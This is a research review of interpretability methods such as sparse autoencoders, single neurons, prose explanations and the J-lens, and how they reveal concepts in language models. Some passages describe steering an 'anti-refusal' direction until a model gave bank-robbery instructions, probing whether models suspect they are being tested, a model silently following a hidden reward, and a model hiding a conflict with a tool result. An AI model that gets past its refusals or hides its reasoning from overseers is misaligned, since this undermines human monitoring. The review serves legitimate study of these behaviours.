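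The team then steered with these directions. Turning up "conspiracy theorist" made a model that could process images explain the origins of the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth in the tone of a conspiracy theorist. Turning up "anti-refusal" made a model give instructions for robbing a bank. The photograph example is useful evidence that the "conspiracy theorist" direction represents a stance, because the stance carried over to a new subject. Prompts about conspiracies could easily have produced a direction for conspiracies as a topic instead. Steering shows that a model can produce a concept, but not when the model represents it without steering, and a direction that can push a model into a persona may be inactive in ordinary use.

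### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network with one wide hidden layer, and researchers train it to reproduce the activations of one layer of a language model:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec, which has length 1, is that feature's direction. In the classic version, training minimizes

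loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalizes errors in the reproduction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, so most of them stay at zero for any given activation.

The toy directions from the start of the report show what the second term does. "Face" was (0.8, 0.6), "error" (0.6, −0.8) and "protein" (0, 1), and the activation was (3, 1). The autoencoder can reproduce it exactly with 3 units of "face" and 1 of "error", a total of 4. Five units of "error" and 5 of "protein" also give exactly (3, 1), but their total is 10, so the first description has the lower loss.

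The same term can produce misleading features. If faces and errors always appeared together in the training text, in the proportion 3 to 1, a single feature along (3, 1) could represent both with a strength of √10, or about 3.2. Two separate features would have a total strength of 3 + 1 = 4, so the autoencoder would learn the merged feature, even if the language model treats the two concepts separately. The autoencoder's features therefore depend on what occurs together in the training data as well as on how the language model represents concepts.

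Labelling is a separate source of error. The passages that activate a feature most can suggest the wrong name, which is why the feature that responds to hoaxes looked like a feature for technical exposition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two practical problems: even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features concern syntax or particular tokens. In one example, an assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. The most active features were about digits and arithmetic. A feature for wrong answers to number puzzles ranked first only when the researchers trained an autoencoder on activations averaged over the whole turn.

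The older complaint is that the reproduction leaves too much out. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's version of them usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers tended to obscure this in papers by reporting the loss on a linear scale, on which a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is a much bigger setback. In the replies, Nanda guessed that autoencoders could still be useful. Because a concept may be in the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, a missing feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

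Two papers from 2025 raised different doubts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested whether features help detect known concepts when labelled data is scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. Features did better than ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results. This is a serious objection to using autoencoders as detectors, but it matters less for discovery, where nobody knows yet which concept to train a probe for.

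Thomas Heap and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on networks with random weights. An automatic scoring procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained networks. Even a random network passes on the identity of its input tokens, so a feature that is active on one particular word should be easy to find and describe. A high interpretability score is therefore not evidence that a feature represents an abstract concept. A feature that responds to the word "error" would score well even if nothing in the network recognizes errors.

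### The case for single neurons

Several papers from late 2026 argue that researchers can do without a learned dictionary. A neuron in an MLP block computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Researchers usually avoid reading neurons directly because each one appears to have several unrelated functions. In a well-known image model, for instance, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, August 2026) still says that each neuron contributes to multiple features in ways that depend on context.

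In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples. In preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, his team treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called each a pole. The team estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

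How many jobs a neuron has depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as training went on, and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the number of jobs rises as weaker activations are included. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90% figure is better read as a claim that most neurons are readable than as a measurement.

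In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its blocks (called experts) for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because almost any description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from random ones. In a harder simulation test, they switched a neuron off and put back activations predicted from its description alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, at least in passages where the neuron is strongly active.

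*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), objects that the sparsity figures come from one model. It reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Individual neurons may still be readable, but a person who wants to know what a large model represents at one token has more of them to read than the percentages suggest.

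Anthropic published its own defence of neurons in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream, using the J-lens to read the added vector. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts' subjects are unrelated, and the automatic description of the passages that activate the neuron does not mention John, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

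In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This partly reconciles the neuron papers with Turner and colleagues, because a neuron can take part in several computations in different contexts and still have one readable effect each time. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. Many neurons therefore probably contribute to a concept such as "fraud" in the residual stream, and finding one that adds it is only part of the explanation.

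Neurons can be used without training anything further. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their activating passages, descriptions and J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. Arora and colleagues had earlier found that neurons are as sparse a description as autoencoder features. Given both results, it is hard to justify training an autoencoder before looking at the neurons.

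### Descriptions in prose

A natural language autoencoder produces connected text instead of a list of words or features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) starts with two copies of the language model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, must recover the activation from these paragraphs alone.

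Untrained copies produce nonsense, because the verbalizer has never seen an activation from a middle layer as an input. The researchers therefore start by training both on summaries: Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes a text up to some token, and the verbalizer learns to produce that summary from the activation at the token, while the reconstructor learns the reverse. Then they drop the summaries and use reinforcement learning. As with the oracle lens, the reward depends on how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation, but here the reconstructor keeps learning too, from the verbalizer's latest texts. They measure success as

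fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared distance of activations from their average)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8.

The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle learn a code that stores information in, for example, the order of the paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points of an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. The score fell only a little each time, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

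False statements are the bigger problem. One explanation of a text on Korean historical records mentioned a specific chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not contain. Statements about a text's theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. The reward may help explain this, because a false detail can still help the reconstructor. Naming a Korean chronicle helps it arrive at "Korean history" even if the text never mentions the chronicle. Deleting individual true statements harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false ones related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones.

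Readers can easily catch these errors by comparing the explanation with the text, but they can't check a statement such as "the model suspects a trick" this way. The researchers advise readers to look for themes and to trust a statement more when it recurs at several tokens, since recurring statements about the text were more often true. It is unknown whether this also holds for statements about the model's own assessments. The verbalizer is also as capable as the model it describes, so it could draw a conclusion from the activation that the original model never drew, much as the tuned lens skips ahead to the answer.

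Researchers can test an explanation by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". In the explanation, the researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, the carrots with cheese and "habit" with "house". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time and some completions were odd.

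That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may only have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a single token and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention any number, so this is better evidence that the explanation had captured something about how the model understood the situation.

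### How far the methods agree

If two methods find the same concept in the same activation, the result is less likely to be an artefact of either method. Several comparisons exist, most of them between the J-lens and another method.

Gurnee and colleagues also built probes, without using the lens, for the unspoken intermediate step in a question. For "China", they averaged activations over prompts that imply the country through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the mean over all the intermediate concepts. Only about 10–15% of the probe's variance lay in the J-space, but this part had most of the effect, as in the earlier swap experiment. Exchanging it for the corresponding part of another country's probe changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60%). Exchanging the rest of the probe changed the answer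 in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space strengths fixed.

To compare the lens with a sparse autoencoder, the researchers passed each feature's direction through the lens and measured how sharply the scores picked out a few words. Their measure was excess kurtosis:

excess kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is 0 for scores that follow a bell curve. In a vocabulary of 1,000 words, it is about 995 if one word scores 10 and the other 999 score 0. A feature with a high value singles out a few words and so belongs to the J-space, while a feature with a value near 0 doesn't single out any particular words. By this measure, at most about 15% of the autoencoder's dictionary lies inside the J-space. The features outside it are mostly about syntax and bookkeeping.

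This is less disagreement than the 15% suggests, because the J-lens looks for speakable concepts and was not expected to find features for commas. The sharpest features also resemble J-lens vectors in how strongly MLP blocks amplify them. In the middle layers, an MLP block amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. It also strongly amplifies the sharpest 1% of features, but it amplifies the least sharp half hardly more than random directions. In the early workspace layers, it amplifies the sharpest features even more than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that some features are closer to the model's real concepts than the J-lens vectors, which have to correspond to single tokens.

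They also compared how the two methods flag cases where the model suspects a test. J-lens readings matched flags based on autoencoder features with an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a random flagged case has a higher J-lens score than a random unflagged one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is good agreement for methods built so differently. But both read the same activations, and neither is a ground truth for what the model suspects, so they could share mistakes.

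Fraser-Taliente and colleagues approached that problem by changing situations in ways that should make a model more or less suspicious, for example by making test scenarios more realistic. The signs of suspicion in the written explanations rose and fell as expected. On 50 transcripts of real coding work, the method flagged two. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the flags are understandable even if they count as false alarms.

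Their explanations also generally agreed well with sparse autoencoder features, although agreement is hard to score because the explanations are often more specific than any feature. In one case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, showed the same thing. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active on the original problem and outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

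### Imagined Python and a real past tense

In one experiment, the lens and probes gave different results. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, the lens showed "python", but the output of a probe for Python barely changed. When the model read a sentence in the past tense, the output of a probe for tense changed, but the lens output did not.

The weakness of the Python half is that the instruction contains the word "Python". In related experiments by the same researchers, mentioning a concept could bring it into the lens almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. The lens reading may therefore partly reflect the word in the instruction, and it does not pass the test for an abstract concept. The probe's result is more informative because it shows that the model did not start to process the JavaScript as though it were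 Python, even though it followed the instruction or at least reacted to it.

A second experiment supports the claim about the past tense. The researchers gave the model a passage set in the past and varied only the question before it. When they asked for the next word, "past" never appeared in the lens. When they asked for the time of the events, "past" appeared while the model was still reading the passage. The model chose a next word in the right tense even when "past" was absent from the lens, just as it broke lines at the right column when no numbers appeared there.

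"The model represents Python" can mean at least two things. The probe's direction comes from real code and tracks what kind of text the model is processing, so it suits someone who wants to know whether a model recognized the language of a program. The lens vector tracks whether the model is ready to mention Python, so it suits someone who wants to know whether the model has Python in mind. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* similarly distinguishes the J-space from the space in which the model does its thinking, which the J-space can only approximate.

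The disagreement also depends on how the researchers built this probe. A probe's direction comes from its training examples, so the output of a probe trained on examples of imagined Python might well have changed. The experiment therefore shows that the model stores the two kinds of information differently, but it does not settle what probes in general can detect.

In a small test, a forum commenter, Viswanath, split concept vectors into the parts inside and outside the J-space, and injected the outside part into the activations of Llama-70B. When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, the model said no every time, but a natural language autoencoder named the concept in nearly every trial. The injection also raised the log-probability of the concept's word by 21, which multiplies the probability by about 1.3 billion, but the starting probability was so low that the model still never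 said the word.

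## A face drawn in text characters and a protein written in letters

The face and the protein both reach the model as strings of characters, with no word naming either one. The model either recognizes the object from the arrangement of the characters or has memorized that string. A lens reading alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Experiments on other drawings favour recognition for the face, while memorization is the more likely explanation for the protein.

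### What the model saw

The face that Gurnee and colleagues showed the model was ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters, according to their appendix. Their introduction calls it "an image of a face" and Anthropic's summary mentions "recognition of an image", which could suggest a photograph, but the model received no pixels. The small face below illustrates the format and is not the drawing from the paper.

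```
  _____
 /     \
|  @ @  |
|   ^   |
|  \_/  |
 \_____/
```

A language model reads this row by row, and at each token it can use only the text that came before. The underscores at the top could be the start of a table or a blank in a form. "@" usually belongs to an email address and "^" to an exponent. The layout is also harder to follow as a sequence of characters than as a picture on a page. The "^" is diagonally below the second "@", but eight characters separate them, including a line break. To place the nose between the eyes, the model has to track the column in each row.

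The paper's companion code includes an ASCII face that also has a "^" for its nose. At that token, the J-lens shows "nose" in the middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt. The examples in the code use Qwen models, so this kind of reading is probably not limited to Claude.

On the face prompt in Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave what Gurnee and colleagues call a coherent sequence of intermediates in the workspace layers, where the logit lens gave mostly noise. The tuned lens predicted a blank space, which is a sensible guess because a space usually follows an eye or a nose in such a drawing, but the prediction contains no information about what the drawing shows.

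The researchers also tried the oracle lens, the version that produces phrases, on the face in Haiku 4.5. They applied it at layer 67 to the space that ends the row with the eyes. A space is the same token wherever it occurs, so any information about a face at that position must come from earlier in the text.

The "nose" reading is not conclusive evidence that the model recognizes a face. The word isn't in the prompt, and it is unlikely to be a prediction of the next token. But people have long typed ":^)" with "^" as the nose, so the model might just associate the character with the word, much as it associates "shark" with "whale". One control would be to show the model "^" in "2^3", where "nose" should disappear if the reading depends on the face. An earlier study ran a similar control for eyes.

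### When a circle counts as an eye

Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar published *Visual Features Across Modalities* in Anthropic's interpretability updates of October 2025, nine months before the J-lens paper. They wanted to know whether sparse autoencoder features for things like eyes are also active on pictures made of text. They had Claude generate smiley faces as ASCII art and as SVG, a language that describes a picture as a list of shapes with coordinates. They then removed all comments and descriptions that could give away the subject and looked at features from a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5.

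One feature was active on the eyes of the ASCII face, on the eyes of the SVG face, and on written descriptions of eyes in several languages. The researchers then gave an SVG drawing of a dog to the base version of Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model. They found features for many of the dog's body parts, and the ones for eyes, mouth and nose were also active on the ASCII face.

To see what these features depend on, they changed the drawings:

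| Drawing | Feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "@" with no drawing before it | Eyes | Inactive |
| Two "@" after an underscore and the slashes of a forehead | Eyes | Active |
| Small SVG circles after a large circle for the face | Eyes | Active |
| Complete face, but with the eyes moved above the rest | Eyes | Inactive |
| Dog with one eye's circle moved before the torso | Eyes | Reduced on that circle, still active on the other eye and the pupils |
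| Dog with the mouth and tail curves moved away from the eyes in the code | Mouth | Strongest on the red collar |
| Dog drawn by a person, nose listed before the eyes | Nose | Inactive |
| The same dog, nose listed after the eyes | Nose | Active |

The first two rows show that "@" activates the eye feature only once the text has started to look like a head. Likewise, in SVG, a small circle activates it only after a larger shape has established that there is a face or an animal.

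Order matters because the model reads the text from start to end. When an eye comes first, no face has appeared yet, and the model can't later revise its activation at that token. Layering may also explain the result for the eyes. SVG shapes cover the ones listed before them, so a filled face would hide an earlier eye from a person looking at the finished picture too. Layering can't explain the nose of the hand-drawn dog, which activated the feature when it was listed after the eyes, even though that order makes no visible difference unless the shapes overlap. These features therefore track what the text so far suggests, which can differ from what the finished picture shows.

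The features also activate on the wrong shapes. On the dog, the ears and the nose partly activated the feature for eyes, which the researchers compare to people seeing faces in clouds. The mouth feature was briefly active at the start of the tail but stopped as soon as the tail's coordinates began, so the model takes some account of a curve's shape. When the researchers moved the real mouth away from the eyes, the feature was active throughout the collar, a rounded red rectangle, and into the bell. They don't know whether the collar's appearance or its closeness to the eyes caused this. The error is understandable, since a rounded red shape near two eyes would be a mouth in many cartoons. The feature seems to represent a guess that a shape is a mouth.

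The effect of superficial details is less clear. The write-up describes Haiku's eye feature as sensitive to the colour of the circles, the dimensions of the SVG and the number of characters in each ASCII line. Later it describes the features in both models as resilient to changes in colour and radius. Both could be true if such changes weaken a feature without switching it off, but the study gives examples rather than measurements. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

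Smiley faces are so common online that a model could have memorized many of them. Memorization is much less plausible for the dog that a person drew for the study, and the researchers again found features for eyes, mouth, legs and head. They also tried an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle, an unusual subject that the blogger Simon Willison popularized as a test of how well models draw. Features for wheels, feet, tail and eyes were active on the corresponding parts of the code, and one for soft or fluffy texture was active on the wings.

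These are hand-picked successes, and models often fail to recognize text drawings. On *ASCIIEval* (2024), a benchmark of more than 3,000 ASCII drawings, proprietary models given only the text exceeded 70% accuracy in certain categories, and GPT-5 ranked first. Performance depended on the length of the drawing. A simple face is probably one of the easier subjects, so the face prompt is poor evidence of how well a model would recognize drawings in general.

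### Turning a smile into a frown

Tarng and colleagues also tested whether the features can change a drawing. They gave the base version of Sonnet 4.5 the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. The code had no labels. The face was a circle of radius 45, the eyes were two circles of radius 5, and the mouth was this curve:

M 30 60 Q 50 80 70 60

The curve starts at the point (30, 60), ends at (70, 60), and bends towards the control point (50, 80) on the way. Its vertical position, as t runs from 0 to 1, is

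y(t) = (1 − t)² × 60 + 2t(1 − t) × 80 + t² × 60

Halfway along, at t = 1/2, this gives 15 + 40 + 15 = 70. In SVG, y increases downwards, so the middle of the mouth is 10 units lower than its corners, and the face smiles. If the 80 were a 40, the middle would be at 50 and the face would frown. With a 60, the mouth would be a straight line. The expression therefore depends on a single number, and nothing marks it as related to smiling.

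Without steering, the model copied the face and only moved the smile a little lower. When the researchers steered against a "smile" feature, it drew a frown. At about half that strength it drew a straight mouth, so the expression changed gradually. Steering against the same feature also turned the ASCII face's smile into a frown. Steering towards a "cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and a "wrinkles" feature added wrinkles. The results kept the original's bold colours and round shapes. Willison describes other versions that resemble a unicorn, an owl and a lion.

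The researchers found these features by looking for activity on ordinary sentences about smiles, eyes or cats. Steering these features changed the shapes in a drawing, so something the model represents when it reads about smiles also affects the curves it draws. This is stronger evidence than if steering only made the model mention smiles more often. It also largely avoids the objection that steering works by making certain words more or less likely, because a frown in SVG contains no word for an expression.

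The study reports neither success rates nor a comparison with random features. The missing comparison matters less here because steering with a random feature is unlikely to produce whiskers and a muzzle. A bigger limitation is that steering worked best with "motor" features, which mainly affect what the model writes next. The "say smile" feature, for example, is active just before the smile in the ASCII face. "Perceptual" features, which are active on the tokens that depict something, were less effective.

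The experiment therefore shows that a concept found in prose can control a drawing, but it doesn't show that the model relies on its eye or mouth features to recognize a drawing. Researchers could test that by removing the features while the model reads a face, then asking it what the picture shows. The evidence from the J-lens face prompt also consists of readings.

### Photographs, and whose face it is

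ASCII art and SVG are both text, so a feature that is active on both and on prose is still responding only to text. The best-known early evidence on photographs comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata, Voss and colleagues found single neurons in CLIP that responded to one person or character in very different kinds of image. The Spider-Man neuron responded to photographs of someone in the costume, comic-book drawings and the written word "spider".

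These neurons are in the part of CLIP that processes images, so they processed the word as a picture of writing. They show that one neuron can respond to a photograph, a drawing and a name, but not that a language model uses the same direction when it reads the name as text. CLIP's ability to read words in images also made it easy to fool. When the researchers attached a paper "iPod" label to an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod.

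Recognizing that something is a face is a different task from recognizing whose face it is. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see that they are looking at a face but can't tell whose it is. A face detector should respond to any face, including a smiley, while a detector for one person should ignore most faces but respond to that person's name. The Spider-Man neuron detects one character, whose mask hides his face. CLIP's neuron for Donald Trump responded most strongly to images of him and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence, so a detector for one person can also respond to people associated with that person.

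The ASCII and SVG experiments only concern recognizing that a drawing shows a face. Features for eyes and mouths help a model do this, but the drawings don't depict a particular person for it to identify. A reading of "nose" or "face" is therefore no evidence that a model would recognize someone's face.

More recent work has applied the J-lens to photographs, though of objects rather than people. The forum post *Reading into VLM hallucinations using the Jacobian lens* examines LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as text. The picture enters the language model as about 576 image tokens, and the author measured how highly the J-lens ranked the names of objects at those tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. The median rank was 16 for objects in the picture and 430 for a lamp that was not there, or 111 if the question mentioned a lamp.

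The improvement from 430 to 111 is an echo of the question, which is why a word's presence in a reading needs a baseline. The objects in the picture still ranked well above that level, so an echo can't explain their readings. The plain logit lens separated present from absent objects in the same way, so the result does not depend on the J-lens.

The author then swapped "dog" for "cat" at the input tokens while the model was processing a photograph of a Dalmatian. The model described a cat with black and white spots standing on grass. Swapping the two strengths exactly left the animals roughly tied, and a full change took 1.25 to 1.5 times that strength. Swapping two unrelated words had no effect. In photographs of other breeds, details such as a dog's tongue also survived the change to a cat. When a dog and a cup were side by side, the author could change the dog without affecting the cup.

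LLaVA therefore seems to represent an animal's category at least partly separately from its individual features. The dog experiment changed only the category, so it doesn't show whether faces work the same way, with one direction for "face" and others for the details that distinguish people. A comparable test for people would exchange the directions for two well-known athletes and ask LLaVA which sport the person in the photograph plays. If the answer changed to the second athlete's sport, the direction would carry the person's identity, not just the presence of a face.

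The dog result also bears on whether pictures and text share a direction. Each J-lens vector corresponds to a word, so a reading of "dog" at an image token means the image activates a direction that also makes the model more likely to write "dog". LLaVA's design partly explains this. A small trained network converts the image encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process like word vectors, so training encourages a shared format.

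The author also ran a harder test, looking for something similar in the image encoder, before the language model is involved. LLaVA's encoder is a frozen CLIP model with 24 layers and no vocabulary of its own. The author fitted a J-lens to its layers using 144 images, averaged the activations over each picture, and corrected for words that score highly on every image. With these adjustments, a signal for the right word appeared from about layer 10, even for categories that were not among those images. The test only required choosing among 45 words, and the author hesitates to call the signal a general channel for words. The result suggests that some of the shared structure exists in the encoder, but it is much weaker evidence than the readings in the language model.

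### A famous protein

The protein in Gurnee and colleagues' prompt is avGFP, the green fluorescent protein of the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria*. Biologists write each of its 238 amino acids as one letter from an alphabet of 20, so the sequence looks like a string of random letters. In the middle layers, the J-lens gave words for the protein's function, while the tuned lens only predicted the next letter.

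The model may have memorized the avGFP sequence together with its description. avGFP is one of the most widely used proteins in biology, and its sequence appears in databases, papers and patents, often right next to the words "green fluorescent protein". A model could also in principle infer the function from the sequence alone, which would be impressive. Three neighbouring amino acids, at positions 65 to 67, react with one another to form the part that emits light, and the rest of the chain folds into a barrel around them.

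One detail favours memory. For Haiku 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used the protein as one of nine examples of hidden content that the oracle lens can put into phrases, and they applied the lens at the token "ft". In the natural sequence, the letters F and T occur next to each other only once, at positions 8 and 9:

MSKGEEL**FT**

If the prompt contained the natural sequence from the beginning, the model had read only nine of its 238 letters by this token. The part that emits light was still more than fifty letters away. Nine letters are enough to identify a memorized protein, but they reveal almost nothing about how a protein folds or what it does. Nearly all proteins begin with M, so only eight of the letters are informative, with 20⁸, or about 26 billion, possible combinations. Among 250 million unrelated sequences with random letters, we would expect about 0.01 to begin with the same nine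 letters by chance. Any representation of fluorescence at this token would therefore have to come from memorization.

This argument applies to the oracle lens in Haiku 4.5. The J-lens reading in Sonnet 4.5 could come from a later token, where the model had seen more of the sequence. If the letters the tuned lens gave there were correct, that would also suggest memory, because the next amino acid in an unfamiliar protein is hard to predict. Always guessing the most common one would be right only about a tenth of the time.

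The way the model splits text into tokens is another reason to doubt that it analyses the protein's chemistry. The token "ft" combines two amino acids, and changing one letter can change how the letters around it are grouped. Models built for proteins usually have one token per amino acid, which makes it much easier to compare related sequences.

If the model remembered the protein, the concept would be just as abstract, but the reading would be a retrieved fact, like "basketball" at the name "Jordan". It would not show that the model can determine what an unfamiliar protein does.

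Researchers could test this with an obscure fluorescent protein from another animal that has the same barrel shape as avGFP but shares few of its letters and has no well-known description. Memory of avGFP would help little here, but a model that recognizes what such proteins have in common should still produce words for fluorescence. Shuffling avGFP's letters would be only a basic control, because it should remove those words under either explanation.

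The opposite test would keep nearly all of the avGFP sequence but replace the glycine at position 67, without which the light-emitting part can't form. If a model still represents the protein as fluorescent after processing the whole sequence, it is probably relying on the protein's resemblance to avGFP. This test is less decisive than the first, because a model could have learned a good deal about fluorescent proteins in general and still fail to detect that this one change prevents fluorescence.

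## A bug in code

A bug lies in what the code would do when run, whereas a face or a protein is fully present in the characters of the prompt. To notice a bug, a model has to follow the program at least roughly and compare the result with what the program is supposed to do, unless it takes a shortcut such as reacting to an odd-looking token or clumsy style.

### A dictionary that shrinks during a loop

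When Gurnee and colleagues tested the oracle lens on faulty code, the bug was a loop that deletes keys from the dictionary it is looping over. A Python dictionary stores values under labels, which programmers call keys. This short function is not the one from the paper, but it has the same bug:

```python
def drop_empty(d):
    for k in d:
        if d[k] is None:
            del d[k]
    return d
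```

Suppose d is {"a": None, "b": 2}. The loop starts with "a", finds an empty value and deletes the key. The blog post *RuntimeError* explains that the deletion succeeds, but the loop fails when it moves to the next key. Python detects that the dictionary now has one entry instead of two, and stops with the message "RuntimeError: dictionary changed size during iteration" before the function reaches its last line. If d is {"a": 1, "b": 2}, the function deletes nothing and returns normally, so a programmer who tests it only on complete data will miss the bug. The usual fix is to loop over a copy of the keys, with "for k in list(d)".

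Every line of this function is ordinary Python. The "for" line and the "del" line cause an error only together, so a model can't find the bug by looking for one strange token.

When Sonnet 4.5 processed buggy code, the J-lens gave "ERROR", which shows that something is wrong but not what. The oracle lens, which proposes short phrases for an activation, was more specific. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Haiku 4.5 at the indentation before "return", and its ten phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the mistake, and "TypeError: dictionary changed", the start of an error message. When the researchers let the model continue from the same point, it wrote "return d", an ordinary completion of the function.

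By contrast, at "for k" in a block of code, the oracle only predicted the upcoming text. Its prediction, ", v in list(d.items()", is also the safe way to write such a loop.

The anticipated error message is only half right, because Python raises a RuntimeError here, not a TypeError. Haiku may represent the wrong type of error, or the oracle may have added a plausible type when it put the activation into words. Natural language autoencoders make similar mistakes, getting the theme right but the details wrong. The reading is therefore good evidence that Haiku represents a dictionary changing during a loop, but weak evidence that it represents the exact message.

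A useful control would be to replace "d" with "list(d)" in the loop and apply the lens at the same indentation. This removes the bug and leaves nearly all the text unchanged, so phrases about an error should disappear from the lens output.

### The code-error feature of 2024

Two years earlier, Anthropic researchers had found a similar concept by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). One feature was active on a Python function that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It was also active on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, and on other errors, such as dividing by zero or giving a function the wrong type of input. It was inactive on spelling mistakes in English prose.

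The researchers then changed the feature's strength while the model continued an interactive Python session, in which a user types code and the computer prints the result. When they strengthened the feature on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they suppressed it on faulty code, the model wrote the result the code would have given without the bug. In one variant, they added the symbol that marks where the user types the next line, and the model rewrote the code without the bug, although this depended on the details of the prompt.

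The prose test is evidence against the feature representing surprise in general, because a misspelled English word is also surprising but doesn't activate it. The feature could still represent surprise at odd tokens in code. A stricter control would misspell the variable as "rihgt" everywhere in the function, which makes the code odd but correct. If the feature represents bugs, it should be inactive on this code.

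Token probabilities are also a poor guide to whether code works. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) cites earlier work in which they barely separated programs that fail their tests from programs that pass. A direction that separates the two groups much better must therefore contain information that token probabilities don't.

The feature may instead represent the expectation of an error message, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Raising such a feature would produce an error message, and suppressing it would leave the ordinary result as the most likely text. This explanation fits the rewritten code less well, because the computer was not about to print anything at that point.

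The same doubt applies to "ERROR" in the J-lens, which by design lists words the model might output later. The continuation "return d" shows only that Haiku was not about to write an error message. "TypeError: dictionary changed" could still be a prediction of later text. "Delete keys while iterating" is better evidence of a concept of the bug itself, since Python doesn't print that line.

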